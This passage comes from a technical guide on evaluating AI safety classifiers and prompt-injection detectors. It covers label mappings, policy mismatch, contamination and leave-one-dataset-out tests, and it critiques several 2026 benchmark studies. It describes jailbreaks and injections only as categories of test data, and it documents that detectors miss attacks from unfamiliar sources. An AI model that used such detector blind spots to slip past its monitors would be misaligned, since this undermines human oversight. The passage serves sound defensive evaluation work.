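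OR-Bench contains about 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, plus 600 toxic prompts. Language models wrote and checked them. F1 is a poor metric for such a set, and the false positive rate is more informative. A classifier that caught all 600 toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones would have a precision of only 0.13.

### When the dataset and the classifier follow different policies

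Policies can differ in the subjects they cover. The original Llama Guard has six categories, none of which is for privacy, copyright or misinformation. In WildGuardTest, those subjects account for 251 of the 754 harmful prompts in the paper's category breakdown. Some of these prompts might fit Llama Guard's category for criminal planning. If none did, a classifier that applied Llama Guard's policy perfectly would have a recall of 67% and an F1 of 0.80. Llama Guard's actual F1 on WildGuardTest prompts is 0.56, so policy coverage could explain only part of the shortfall. Its F1 is 0.71 on direct requests but 0.33 on jailbreaks, which looks like a real weakness.

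Two policies can also share a category but define violations differently. When a user expresses an intent to self-harm, Meta's unusually strict rule on responses makes even an entirely supportive answer a violation if it does not link to health resources. Annotators applying WildGuardTest's broader rule about content "detrimental to mental health" might well label the same answer safe.

One remedy is to match the categories of the two policies, as OpenAI's researchers tried to do for their moderation set. Inan and colleagues decided against this for their own comparisons because some categories have no counterpart, other matches are a matter of opinion, and the threshold for a violation can differ even when the category names match. They used three scoring rules instead.

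**Maximum over categories.** The classifier's overall score is its highest score in any of its own categories:

ŷᵢ = max over c of ŷ(c, i)

Here ŷ(c, i) is the score for message i in category c. The category does not have to match the dataset's, so a threat that gets a high score for hate speech still counts as a correct detection.

**One category against all others.** To score a single category, the tester counts items in that category as positive and all other items as negative, including unsafe items from other categories. Inan and colleagues could score Llama Guard this way because they could limit its prompt to that category.

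To score **one category against benign items**, the tester again counts one category as positive but first removes unsafe items from other categories. Inan and colleagues used this rule to test commercial services on policies other than the services' own, because there was no clear way to match each service's fixed categories to the dataset's.

An invented example shows how far the results can diverge. Suppose a test set has 800 harmless messages, 50 about weapons and 150 that are unsafe for other reasons. A classifier that can recognise harm but can't tell one kind from another flags 45 of the weapons messages, 120 of the other unsafe ones and 40 harmless ones.

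| Rule | Counted as positive | Counted as negative | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over categories | All 200 unsafe messages | 800 harmless | 0.81 |
| Weapons against all others | 50 about weapons | 950 others | 0.35 |
| Weapons against benign items | 50 about weapons | 800 harmless | 0.67 |

Scoring only against benign items gives optimistic results because it removes the messages the classifier is most likely to confuse with the target category. In the example, this removes 120 false positives. It also raises the base rate from 5% to about 6%, which makes high precision easier to reach.

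In Meta's category comparison, this lenient rule helped Llama Guard's competitors. OpenAI's service still did very badly on weapons, so the rule did not create Llama Guard's lead in that category.

### A benchmark of 14 classifiers

Policy mismatch complicates one of the larger recent comparisons. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 classifiers on 79,331 items from four public datasets. They sorted the items into eight safety categories based on a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and removed subjects such as cybercrime, weapons, fraud and privacy.

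| Source | Safe items | Unsafe items | How the items got their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 35,938 | 31,583 | Perspective scores above 0.5 count as unsafe |
| BeaverTails | 0 | 11,553 | Human labels |
| StrongREJECT | 0 | 154 | All unsafe by design |
| HarmBench | 0 | 103 | All unsafe by design |

StrongREJECT and HarmBench are lists of harmful requests for testing chatbots. The results are percentages, sorted by recall, which Harsh and colleagues chose as their main metric because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm.

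| Classifier | Recall | Precision | F1 | Recall, RealToxicityPrompts | Recall, BeaverTails | Recall, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84.0 | 68.8 | 75.6 | 80.1 | 94.8 | 100 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 77.3 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 73.0 | 88.3 | 99.0 |
| WildGuard | 73.8 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 66.6 | 93.1 | 100 |
| MD-Judge | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.0 | 62.2 | 94.2 | 99.0 |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8 | 76.8 | 72.6 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
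| DynaGuard | 66.6 | 77.2 | 71.5 | 59.4 | 85.3 | 98.1 |
| DuoGuard | 63.6 | 76.1 | 69.3 | 56.3 | 83.4 | 68.9 |
| EthicalEye | 60.3 | 67.1 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 30.8 | 6.8 |
| PoliteGuard | 58.7 | 56.9 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 52.5 | 16.5 |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 51.1 | 74.0 | 60.4 | 39.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45.5 | 82.2 | 58.6 | 37.9 | 65.3 | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3 | 78.5 | 46.8 | 22.0 | 63.1 | 92.2 |
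| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 24.9 | 80.7 | 38.0 | 20.2 | 36.3 | 80.6 |
| MetaHateBERT | 15.8 | 65.4 | 25.4 | 17.9 | 10.2 | 1.9 |

Harsh and colleagues conclude that Qwen3Guard performs best and that larger models are not safer. They also conclude that widely used classifiers such as Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard are dangerously conservative, meaning too reluctant to flag.

The ranking by recall is a poor guide to quality. A rule that flagged every message would rank first on recall, at 100%, but seventh on F1, at 70.7%. PoliteGuard, which detects impoliteness, ranks above both Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard on recall, although its verdicts have a correlation of only 0.05 with the labels, where 0 would be chance. Qwen3Guard ranks fifth by correlation, behind Nemotron, Granite Guardian, DynaGuard and WildGuard, and the published rates imply that it flagged about 46% of the safe items.

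The evidence on model size is also limited. Harsh and colleagues describe an inverse correlation between size and recall, but the coefficient they report is positive (0.21) and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their 14 models also differ in training data and policy, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Comparisons within one model family are more informative, and the Qwen Team's results include two. On English prompts, Qwen3Guard's average F1 rises from 88.1 to 90.0 as the model grows from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, while ShieldGemma's is about 70 at both 9 and 27 billion.

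### What low recall on this benchmark means

RealToxicityPrompts supplies 85% of the benchmark's items and all of its safe ones. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), the dataset contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, scored by Perspective. These sentences are not requests to a chatbot. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) explains that the dataset's creators split each sentence into a "prompt" and a "continuation" to test how language models would complete the prompt, and argues that the dataset does not represent how people use chatbots.

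Harsh and colleagues averaged the Perspective scores of each sentence's two halves for seven kinds of toxicity, and labeled the sentence unsafe if the highest average exceeded 0.5. But they list testing only prompts as a limitation. If the classifiers received only the first half of each sentence, the labels depend partly on text that the classifiers weren't given.

Perspective's scores have changed over time because Google has updated it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports new scores for the same sentences, with about 11,000 prompts above 0.5, compared with about 22,000 in the original release. Since about half the toxic prompts lost that label after an update, the label is a weak standard for calling a classifier dangerous.

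Most of the benchmark's unsafe sentences are also close to the cut-off. Harsh and colleagues repeated their analysis with cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 relabels 24,021 of the 31,583 unsafe sentences as safe. They report that the ranking stays stable, which is true of the top three on recall. On F1, however, Qwen3Guard ranks first at 0.3, second at 0.5 and tenth at 0.7.

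But borderline sentences don't fully explain the low recall. The published figures imply that gpt-oss-safeguard flagged only about 27% of sentences scoring above 0.7, and Llama Guard 4 about 29%. Either these models miss a lot of obvious harm or their definition of harm differs from Perspective's.

For Llama Guard 4, a different policy is the more likely explanation. It caught 92% of HarmBench's harmful requests but only 12% of the items in the benchmark's profanity category, and its 14 hazard categories do not include profanity. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows a similar pattern from a separate run, in which Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 97.2 on HarmBench's prompts and 37.6 on the English part of RTP-LX, a multilingual dataset derived from RealToxicityPrompts. EthicalEye has the opposite profile, with the third-highest recall on RealToxicityPrompts but only 7% on HarmBench, so Llama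 Guard 4 would be a much better choice for an operator worried about requests for dangerous help.

The case of gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to judge. Harsh and colleagues gave it a policy for each NIST category, so its instructions should have covered profanity and threats. It also caught only 36% of the BeaverTails items, whose labels are unrelated to Perspective. But those labels describe responses, so if the model saw only the prompts, some of the items were harmless questions labelled harmful because of the answers that followed. The model is unlikely to be generally unable to recognise harm, because its F1 on ToxicChat was about 80% in OpenAI's own test, though OpenAI wrote the policy for that test. Relabelling a few hundred of the missed items by hand, using the policies in the model's prompt, would help settle the question.

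The benchmark could have included safe items from another source. Harsh and colleagues explain the lack of them by describing the other three datasets as exclusively harmful, but 1,288 of the 3,021 BeaverTails items that Rao and colleagues used are safe. Keeping such items would have shown how often each classifier wrongly flags safe chatbot conversations. Some classifiers may also have trained on the benchmark's BeaverTails items, because these were selected from a set of 27,186, the size of the training split in the dataset's smaller release.

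### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard ranks first when its third label, "controversial", is counted as unsafe, as Harsh and colleagues did. Counting it as safe lowers recall from 83.97% to 46.75% and moves the model to tenth. Precision rises from 68.79% to 89.12%, the highest of any classifier in the study.

These figures imply that Qwen3Guard called about 30,200 items controversial, 38% of the benchmark. By the benchmark's labels, roughly 16,150 were unsafe and 14,050 safe. In defending the merger, Harsh and colleagues correctly note that a production system must either block or allow a message. But on this data, blocking every controversial message would have added nearly as many false alarms as correct detections.

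How the Qwen Team created the "controversial" label helps explain this. They split their training data in half and trained two models on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one model flagged more readily than the other. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and the team marked a message as controversial when the two models disagreed. The label therefore marks messages near the boundary between safe and unsafe in Qwen's data, and strict and loose modes work much like two thresholds on a single classifier.

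The Qwen Team presents the modes as a way to match different policies. Before a final round of label cleaning, they compared F1 scores on prompts for versions of the 4-billion-parameter model trained with and without the third label.

| Test set | Without the label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
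| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |

Loose mode gains about ten points on ToxicChat and OpenAI's set, where the labellers were more permissive, and strict mode gains nearly five on Aegis. On Aegis 2.0, neither mode beats the two-label version. The gains show that a large part of a classifier's error on a public dataset can come from where it sets the boundary between safe and unsafe content. Like the Qwen Team's published averages, they depend on choosing the better mode for each dataset.

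The mode matters less for responses than for prompts. On BeaverTails, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 86.6 in strict mode and 85.5 in loose mode. The Qwen Team suggests that datasets' labels differ more for prompts because some policies block a risky question at once, while others allow it on the assumption that the chatbot will answer safely.

NVIDIA had taken a similar approach with Aegis's "Needs Caution" label by releasing two classifiers. Aegis-Guard-Defensive treats content with that label as harmful, and Aegis-Guard-Permissive treats it as benign. On OpenAI's moderation set, Rao and colleagues measured F1 scores of 67.5 for the defensive version and 74.7 for the permissive one. Testers using Qwen3Guard have to state which rule they applied, but with Aegis-Guard the classifier's name in a results table shows it.

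### Writing down a label mapping

A label mapping is the rule that turns the dataset's labels and the classifier's outputs into the same two classes, safe and unsafe. Testers should write it before they see any scores, because several mappings are usually defensible and testers may be tempted to keep the one that gives the best score.

1. Record the dataset's release and split, then count the items and the share labelled unsafe. If the counts differ from the published ones, find out why before going further.
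2. State whether the labels judge prompts or responses, and give the classifier the same text that the labellers judged. If they saw the user's message as context, include it.
3. Define "unsafe" in terms of the dataset's own columns. Cover every combination of labels, including missing ones.
4. List every output the classifier can give and assign it to a class. For a third label such as "controversial", choose the main rule by reading the dataset's policy, and commit to reporting the other rule as well.
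5. Put the two policies side by side and mark each of the dataset's categories as covered, partly covered or not covered by the classifier's policy. Report a score on all items, and a separate one without the categories that are not covered.
6. For results by category, name the scoring rule and use the same one for every classifier. If that is impossible, state which classifiers got the easier rule.
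7. Date the document and save it with the code. If a mistake turns up later, correct it openly and give the score under both versions.

A mapping for Qwen3Guard on ToxicChat might look like this.

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Data | Release 0124, test half, human-labelled items only |
| Text to classify | The user's message, without the chatbot's reply |
| Unsafe in the dataset | The toxicity label is 1 |
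| Jailbreaking label | Does not change the class; report recall on these items separately |
| "Controversial" output | Safe in the main score, because the labellers were permissive; report strict mode too |
| Known conflict | Qwen3Guard treats any jailbreak attempt as a violation, so count flags on jailbreaks that ToxicChat labels non-toxic |

Estimating the score a perfect classifier would get also helps. The tester randomly draws 100 items labelled unsafe and 100 labelled safe, hides the labels and judges each item by the classifier's policy. Suppose this confirms 80 of the unsafe labels and 95 of the safe ones. A classifier that followed its policy perfectly would then have an F1 of about 0.75 on ToxicChat's 362 unsafe and 2,491 safe messages.

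## Measuring how much familiar data raises a score

Even with a careful label mapping, a classifier may score well because it was trained on the test data or very similar data. Test data can be familiar in three ways: the training set may contain the test items or near copies of them (contamination), it may contain other items from the same source, or the same people or model may have labelled both sets. A search for duplicate text can find contamination, but not a shared source or shared labellers.

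### The same items

A classifier that trained on a test item can get it right by recalling the label, even if it would misjudge a slightly different message. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained a small Polish safety classifier on 26,248 texts and accidentally included the test data of PL-Guard, a Polish safety benchmark, in their training pool. An exact-text comparison found 899 of PL-Guard's 900 test items in the pool, so they dropped the benchmark from their evaluation.

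The same audit found none of the 520 prompts from Gadzi Język, the main outside test, in the training data. But the benchmark still influenced training and model selection in ways a duplicate search can't detect. Górski and colleagues noticed that its prompts are mostly commands, such as "Write how...", while most of their training texts were statements, so they generated 812 training prompts in the benchmark's style. They also chose their best model by its score on the benchmark, which they disclose as a source of bias.

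Exact matching also misses copies with small changes, so many teams compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *SafeMCP* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, gives a formula for the overlap:

R_N = 100% × (test n-grams that also occur in the training set) / (all test n-grams)

The run length n greatly affects the measured overlap for short prompts. A 12-word prompt contains six runs of seven words. If the training set contains the same prompt with only the sixth word changed, all six runs include that word and the overlap is 0%. With runs of three words, seven of the ten match and the overlap is 70%.

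*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports 0% overlap in runs of 10 and 13 words between a guardrail's training data and its two test benchmarks. This is good evidence against long verbatim copies, but the check can't detect copied prompts of fewer than ten words. Testers can search for shorter matching runs to find candidates, then compare embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to find paraphrases and translations. They should read the closest pairs, because many harmless prompts share stock phrases.

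A quicker check is whether the test messages were written after the classifier was trained, since it can't have trained on messages that did not yet exist. A dataset's release date can mislead, because its messages may be much older. For example, Aegis came out in 2024, after the first Llama Guard, but its prompts come from Anthropic's human preference data, which Meta had already used to build Llama Guard's training set. Some prompts may therefore be in both datasets, with different labels. The language model underneath a classifier may also have been trained on public test sets during its original training, which the classifier's developer often can't check.

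### The same source or the same labellers

New messages from a familiar source share subjects, length, wording and format with the training data. Rao and colleagues measured how much this can matter by removing parts of WildGuard's training set. Removing 1,888 prompts from public collections of real chatbot conversations, about 2% of the data, lowered WildGuard's F1 by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, which also comes from real conversations. Its average F1 over five public prompt sets fell by 2.2 points, and the drop on ToxicChat accounts for nearly all of that.

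Using the extra data is legitimate and would help an operator whose users write similar messages, but the higher ToxicChat score is weaker evidence about other kinds of traffic. Removing the machine-written jailbreaks from the training data had a similar effect on WildGuard's own test set, where F1 on jailbreaks fell by 8.4 points. Rao and colleagues had used the same method to produce the training and test prompts.

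When the same labeller influences both the training and test labels, the classifier's score rises because its borderline decisions resemble those in the test labels. GPT-4 filtered the responses in WildGuard's training set by judging whether each had its intended label. Rao and colleagues also used GPT-4's verdicts to choose which of the test set's human labels to recheck, so a classifier that had picked up GPT-4's habits could gain a little. In the team's audit of 500 items, GPT-4 matched the human majority on 92% of prompt-harm labels but only 82% of response-harm labels, which leaves more room for its habits to affect scores on responses.

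A tester can ask new people to label a sample of the test set under the same policy, without showing them the original labels. If the classifier agrees with the original labels much more often than with the new ones, some of its score probably reflects the original labellers' habits.

### Which classifiers trained on which datasets

The best evidence is the developer's list of training sources, but developers often don't publish one. Of the nine open-weight classifiers that Rao and colleagues listed in 2024, only WildGuard, Aegis-Guard and BeaverDam (a response classifier from the creators of BeaverTails) had public training data.

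The table below covers classifiers with at least some documented sources. A sibling training split is a set of training items from the same dataset as the test items.

| Classifier | Test sets whose sibling training split it used | Other familiar test data |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | WildGuardTest | Aegis, because WildGuard trained on prompts from the data behind Aegis's training set |
| Aegis-Guard, both versions | Aegis | None documented |
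| BeaverDam | BeaverTails | None documented |
| GuardReasoner-8B | ToxicChat, WildGuardTest | Not established |
| Iris Content Guard | WildGuardTest, Aegis 2.0 | Possibly others, because some public training sources are unnamed |
| LoRA-Guard | ToxicChat or OpenAI's moderation set, depending on the version | None documented |
| Llama Guard, first version | None known | Aegis, because both use Anthropic's preference data |

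For a classifier missing from this table, such as Qwen3Guard or ShieldGemma, the tester should check whether the developer's documentation names the training datasets. If it doesn't, the entry should be "unknown", since a large training set may well include public data.

Results tables do not always show when a model is tested on familiar data. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes all its guard models as running in "zero-shot mode" on eight benchmarks, one of which is Aegis. One of the models is NVIDIA's Aegis guard, which the paper includes as an in-distribution test.

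A tester who can't retrain a classifier can still look for signs that familiar data raises its score by comparing it with a general-purpose model on several test sets. The next table uses the F1 scores that Rao and colleagues published. Each number is the classifier's F1 minus GPT-4's on the same test set, which partly corrects for some sets being harder than others.

| Classifier and task | Its developer's own test set | Lead over GPT-4 there | Lead over GPT-4 on other public sets |
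|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverDam, responses | BeaverTails | +3.8 | −27.7 to +4.2 |
| HarmBench's Mistral classifier, responses | HarmBench | +0.9 | −19.3 to −10.9 |
| OpenAI's moderation service, prompts | OpenAI's moderation set | +8.5 | −90.4 to −37.0 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive, prompts | Aegis | +0.4 | −22.3 to +1.7 |
| WildGuard, prompts | WildGuardTest | +1.0 | −1.1 to +5.0 |

The first three classifiers beat GPT-4 on their own developers' test sets and usually score far below it on others. Familiar messages are only part of the reason, because each developer's test set also follows that developer's policy, and OpenAI's service has no categories for many of the requests in HarmBench.

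On its own test set, WildGuard has little advantage over GPT-4. But GPT-4 isn't a neutral comparison there, because it wrote some of the prompts and helped audit the labels. WildGuard's largest lead is on Aegis, and it had trained on prompts related to that test set.

### How a leave-one-dataset-out test works

A developer who can retrain the classifier can measure the effect of a familiar source more directly. The usual method, cross-validation, mixes all the datasets, splits the mixture at random into several parts, and tests on each part after training on the others. Messages from every source end up on both sides of the split. A leave-one-dataset-out test removes a whole dataset from training instead:

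LODO_i = Metric(f trained on every dataset except D_i, tested on D_i)

Here D_i is the dataset left out, f is the classifier, and Metric can be accuracy, F1 or another score. The developer repeats this for each dataset, so seventeen datasets require seventeen training runs.

Here is an invented example with three datasets, A, B and C. To fill the last column, the developer trains three classifiers, each on a different pair of datasets, and tests each one on the dataset left out of its training.

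| Dataset | Contents | Correct in cross-validation | Correct when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 jailbreaks, all unsafe | 396 (99%) | 280 (70%) |
| B | 400 office emails, all safe | 396 (99%) | 340 (85%) |
| C | 200 chat prompts, half unsafe | 180 (90%) | 130 (65%) |
| Total | 1,000 messages | 972 (97.2%) | 750 (75%) |

The gap is 22.2 points. The cross-validation score is so high partly because A and B each contain only one class. A rule that used only the source of a message, not whether it was harmful, would classify all 800 messages in A and B correctly. If it also labelled everything in C "unsafe", it would reach 90% overall.

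The separate rows are more useful than the total. A has no safe messages, so its 70% is recall. B has only safe messages, so its 85% means a false positive rate of 15%. Only C requires the classifier to separate safe messages from unsafe ones. If its 130 correct answers on C are 50 unsafe prompts flagged and 80 safe ones allowed, its F1 is 0.59, worse than the 0.67 it would get by flagging every prompt.

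Leaving out A removes familiar data, but it also removes 400 of the 500 unsafe training messages, so part of the gap comes from having fewer unsafe examples to learn from. A useful control is to remove 400 unsafe messages at random from the mixture, retrain, and see how much accuracy falls.

### A leave-one-dataset-out study with 18 datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this test to detectors of malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as an email to make a model disobey its user or operator. The harmless prompts come from sources such as office email and collections of ordinary instructions. One password dataset had only 114 prompts, so Fomin merged it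 with a similar one, leaving 17 datasets to hold out one at a time.

The detectors are linear probes that take as input a language model's hidden state at the end of the user's message. Fomin fitted them by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the hidden state's values into a probability that the prompt is malicious. Fomin repeated this with four language models.

| Language model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC with the dataset left out | Reported gap, in points |
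|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUROCs in the last row imply a gap of 16.9 points, slightly more than the reported 16.5. An ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed the problem, because the Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on the official test splits of six datasets whose training splits were in the pool.

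The effect varies a lot between datasets. These are the Llama probe's accuracies on the six with official test splits.

| Dataset | Share malicious in Fomin's pool | Official test split | Whole dataset left out | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
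| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so the smallest gaps may be noise. Deepset's official test split has only 116 prompts.

Results also varied between models. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent injections and the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none. Both probes had near-perfect cross-validation scores, so a developer could not have predicted the Qwen probe's failure from those scores.

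#### Why recognising the dataset helps

Of the 17 datasets, six are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so an example's source often gives away its label, as it did in SafePhi's training data. Based on Fomin's class counts, a rule that used only the source would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the Llama probe on datasets left out of its training.

Fomin also tested whether the hidden states reveal which dataset an example came from. A classifier trained on the raw hidden states, which the main probe also used, named the correct dataset 89.1% of the time. Accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The information needed for the shortcut was therefore easily available.

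To look for shortcuts among the features, Fomin measured how well each feature's weight survives the removal of a dataset:

r_j = the minimum over i of w_j(without D_i) / w_j(all datasets)

Here w_j is the weight of feature j. A value near 1 means the feature stays useful whichever dataset is missing, while a value near or below 0 means its usefulness depends on one dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 fell below 0.5 for Llama and 22 for Gemma. The 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary, and other reasonable choices put Llama's share between 14% and 56%.

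Single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap, which still averaged 12.5 points across five datasets that mix harmless and malicious prompts. That average excludes BIPIA, an injection dataset that is 95% malicious. Fomin reports an average of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, which doesn't fit the main results because no single dataset has a gap that large. The Llama probe gets 63.1% of BIPIA right when BIPIA is left out of training, so the gap there can't exceed 36.9 points, and the largest gap among the other five is 22.2. The table above still supports a gap in mixed datasets, with large ones for Jayavibhav and Qualifire.

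#### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies. Some gave more weight to small datasets or balanced the types of attack and the two classes. Another, domain-adversarial training, penalises a classifier for using information that identifies the dataset. Their average effects on left-out data ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

Deleting the 16 directions in the hidden states that best identified the dataset reduced accuracy the most. Deleting 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also helps to detect attacks, so it is hard to remove that information without making detection worse.

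Removing the 14 suspicious Llama features changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, so it did little to explain the gap. Other features seem to have taken their place, and Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. The probe could identify datasets and does worse on new ones, but the link between these two findings is still an inference.

#### How far the result extends

Several details of the method could make the gap look larger or smaller. AUROC can only be calculated on data that contains both classes, so Fomin pooled the predictions for all 17 left-out datasets. Each dataset's predictions came from a different probe, and a score of 0.7 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. Pooling can therefore lower AUROC even if each probe ranks the examples in its own dataset well.

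The left-out scores are also too high for two other reasons. About 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, have exact copies in another dataset, so leaving out one dataset does not remove its copies from the rest. For the models other than Llama, Fomin also chose which layer to probe by its accuracy on the left-out datasets.

Training on a related dataset can also raise a classifier's score on one that was left out. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and when only one is left out, the classifier still trains on the other. When Fomin left out both, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. To learn how a classifier handles a new kind of message, developers should leave out the whole group of closely related datasets.

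The study measures how much familiar data raises the scores of probes that Fomin trained to detect prompt attacks. Its results do not apply to WildGuard or Llama Guard, whose training data, methods and tasks are different. Fomin did run Llama Guard and another Meta detector, PromptGuard 2, on the same datasets, but without retraining them, so the effect of familiar data on their scores can't be calculated. Repeating the training of a large fine-tuned classifier for every dataset could also take a lot of computation.

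### Other tests that split data by source

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared a random split with a split by source for jailbreak detectors. They combined nine sources and removed duplicates, which left 43,523 prompts. In the source split, they trained on four sources and tested on the other five. Of the three detectors in the table below, LightGBM is a set of decision trees that here uses word and character frequencies, and the other two are fine-tuned language models.

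| Classifier | Recall, random split | Recall, new sources | F1, random split | F1, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.959 | 0.260 | 0.968 | 0.412 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.955 | 0.479 | 0.963 | 0.645 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.971 | 0.665 | 0.974 | 0.795 |

Recall is a better guide than F1 here, because 97% of the new-source test set is malicious and flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.985. The kind of message changed along with the source. Several of the new sources, including AdvBench and HarmBench, list direct harmful requests, whereas the training sources contain many jailbreak templates. A model that had learned to recognize templates would miss direct requests.

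One result in the study also looks contaminated. Gemma-2B's F1 on the new-source test rose from 0.795 to 0.997 when Majhi and colleagues trained it on the random split instead. They made that split by shuffling all nine sources and putting 70% of the prompts into training. Unless they removed the overlap, about 70% of the new-source test prompts were also in the training data, so the rise of 0.2 would measure the benefit of training on most of the test answers.

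Mamba-130M, a small language model in the same study, may have had this advantage too. Majhi and colleagues attribute its F1 of 0.981 on the new sources to its understanding of attackers' intent. However, its scores on both tests came from a single trained version. If that version's jailbreak training data was the random split, it included most of the new-source prompts.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, removed text shared between their training and outside test sets. They trained on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and an injection dataset. RoBERTa, a small language model, scored a macro F1 of 0.954 on new prompts from those sources and 0.748 on a mix of HarmBench requests and harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

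A classifier can score higher on a new source than on familiar ones. Akinrele and Gowda's simplest model, based on word frequencies, scored 0.595 on familiar sources and 0.808 on an unfamiliar injection test. That test included harmless prompts written to resemble attacks, but its wording apparently still revealed which prompts were attacks. Comparing scores on two different test sets mixes the effect of familiarity with a difference in difficulty. A leave-one-dataset-out test largely avoids this problem, because the developer can score the same messages twice, once in cross-validation and once with their whole dataset left out of training.

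### Did one detector memorise its test?

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report a much larger fall. They tested version 2 of a prompt-injection detector from the company ProtectAI. Its F1 was 1.000 on a 50-item test set they had generated with a language model, and 0.000 on the 200 items of JBB-Behaviors, a public set of harmful and harmless requests. They interpret this as evidence that the detector had memorised data overlapping with the first test.

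Neves and colleagues' evidence for memorisation is the fall in score. The 50 items were new and private, so the detector could have seen them only if the language model had reproduced public prompts. They acknowledge that the model may have reproduced known attack patterns, but a familiar pattern is much weaker evidence of memorisation than a copied prompt. A detector could also score perfectly on 50 items without memorisation if the attacks are easy to spot.

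A change of task explains the fall better. The 50-item set contains injections and jailbreaks, which ProtectAI built its detector to find. JBB-Behaviors contains plain requests for harmful help, with no attempt to override a model's instructions. An injection detector can correctly label these requests "no injection" under its own policy.

Results from other teams fit this explanation:

- Fomin found that the same detector caught all of the password-extraction attempts and 73.6% of jailbreaks, but none of the plain harmful requests.
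- Majhi and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.721 on their random mix and 0.004 on the new sources, which include JBB-Behaviors.
- Akinrele and Gowda measured a macro F1 of 0.724 on Qualifire, a standard injection benchmark, close to the 0.730 of their own best model there.

The score of 0.000 is also misleading. Neves and colleagues present it as the detector's best F1 over a range of thresholds. But half of the JBB-Behaviors items are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag everything would give an F1 of 0.667. They must have used a fixed threshold or searched too narrow a range. The detector does rank harmful requests above harmless ones, but only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.600. GuardNet, the team's own detector, had a best F1 of 0.714 on this set, only slightly better than flagging everything. It wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless requests.

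Some memorisation is still possible. A test for it would keep the task the same and change only how familiar the data is, for example by comparing the detector's recall on old public injections with its recall on new ones of the same type and difficulty. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) treats a drop on newly written prompts as possible evidence of contamination, but the new prompts may also be harder.

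## Running the classifier with the right prompt, parser and version

A classifier can also get a surprising score because the tester ran it incorrectly. This is easy to do with classifiers built on language models, because a badly formed prompt rarely causes an error. The model still outputs something, and the tester's code still turns it into a number.

### The files behind a model's name

A checkpoint is a saved set of model weights. Developers often publish one on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, along with example code and a chat template. The template is a short program that arranges the user's message, the policy and the instructions in the layout the model learned in training. Any of these files can change while the model's name stays the same. Each version has an identifier called a commit hash, and a tester who doesn't specify a hash normally gets the latest version.

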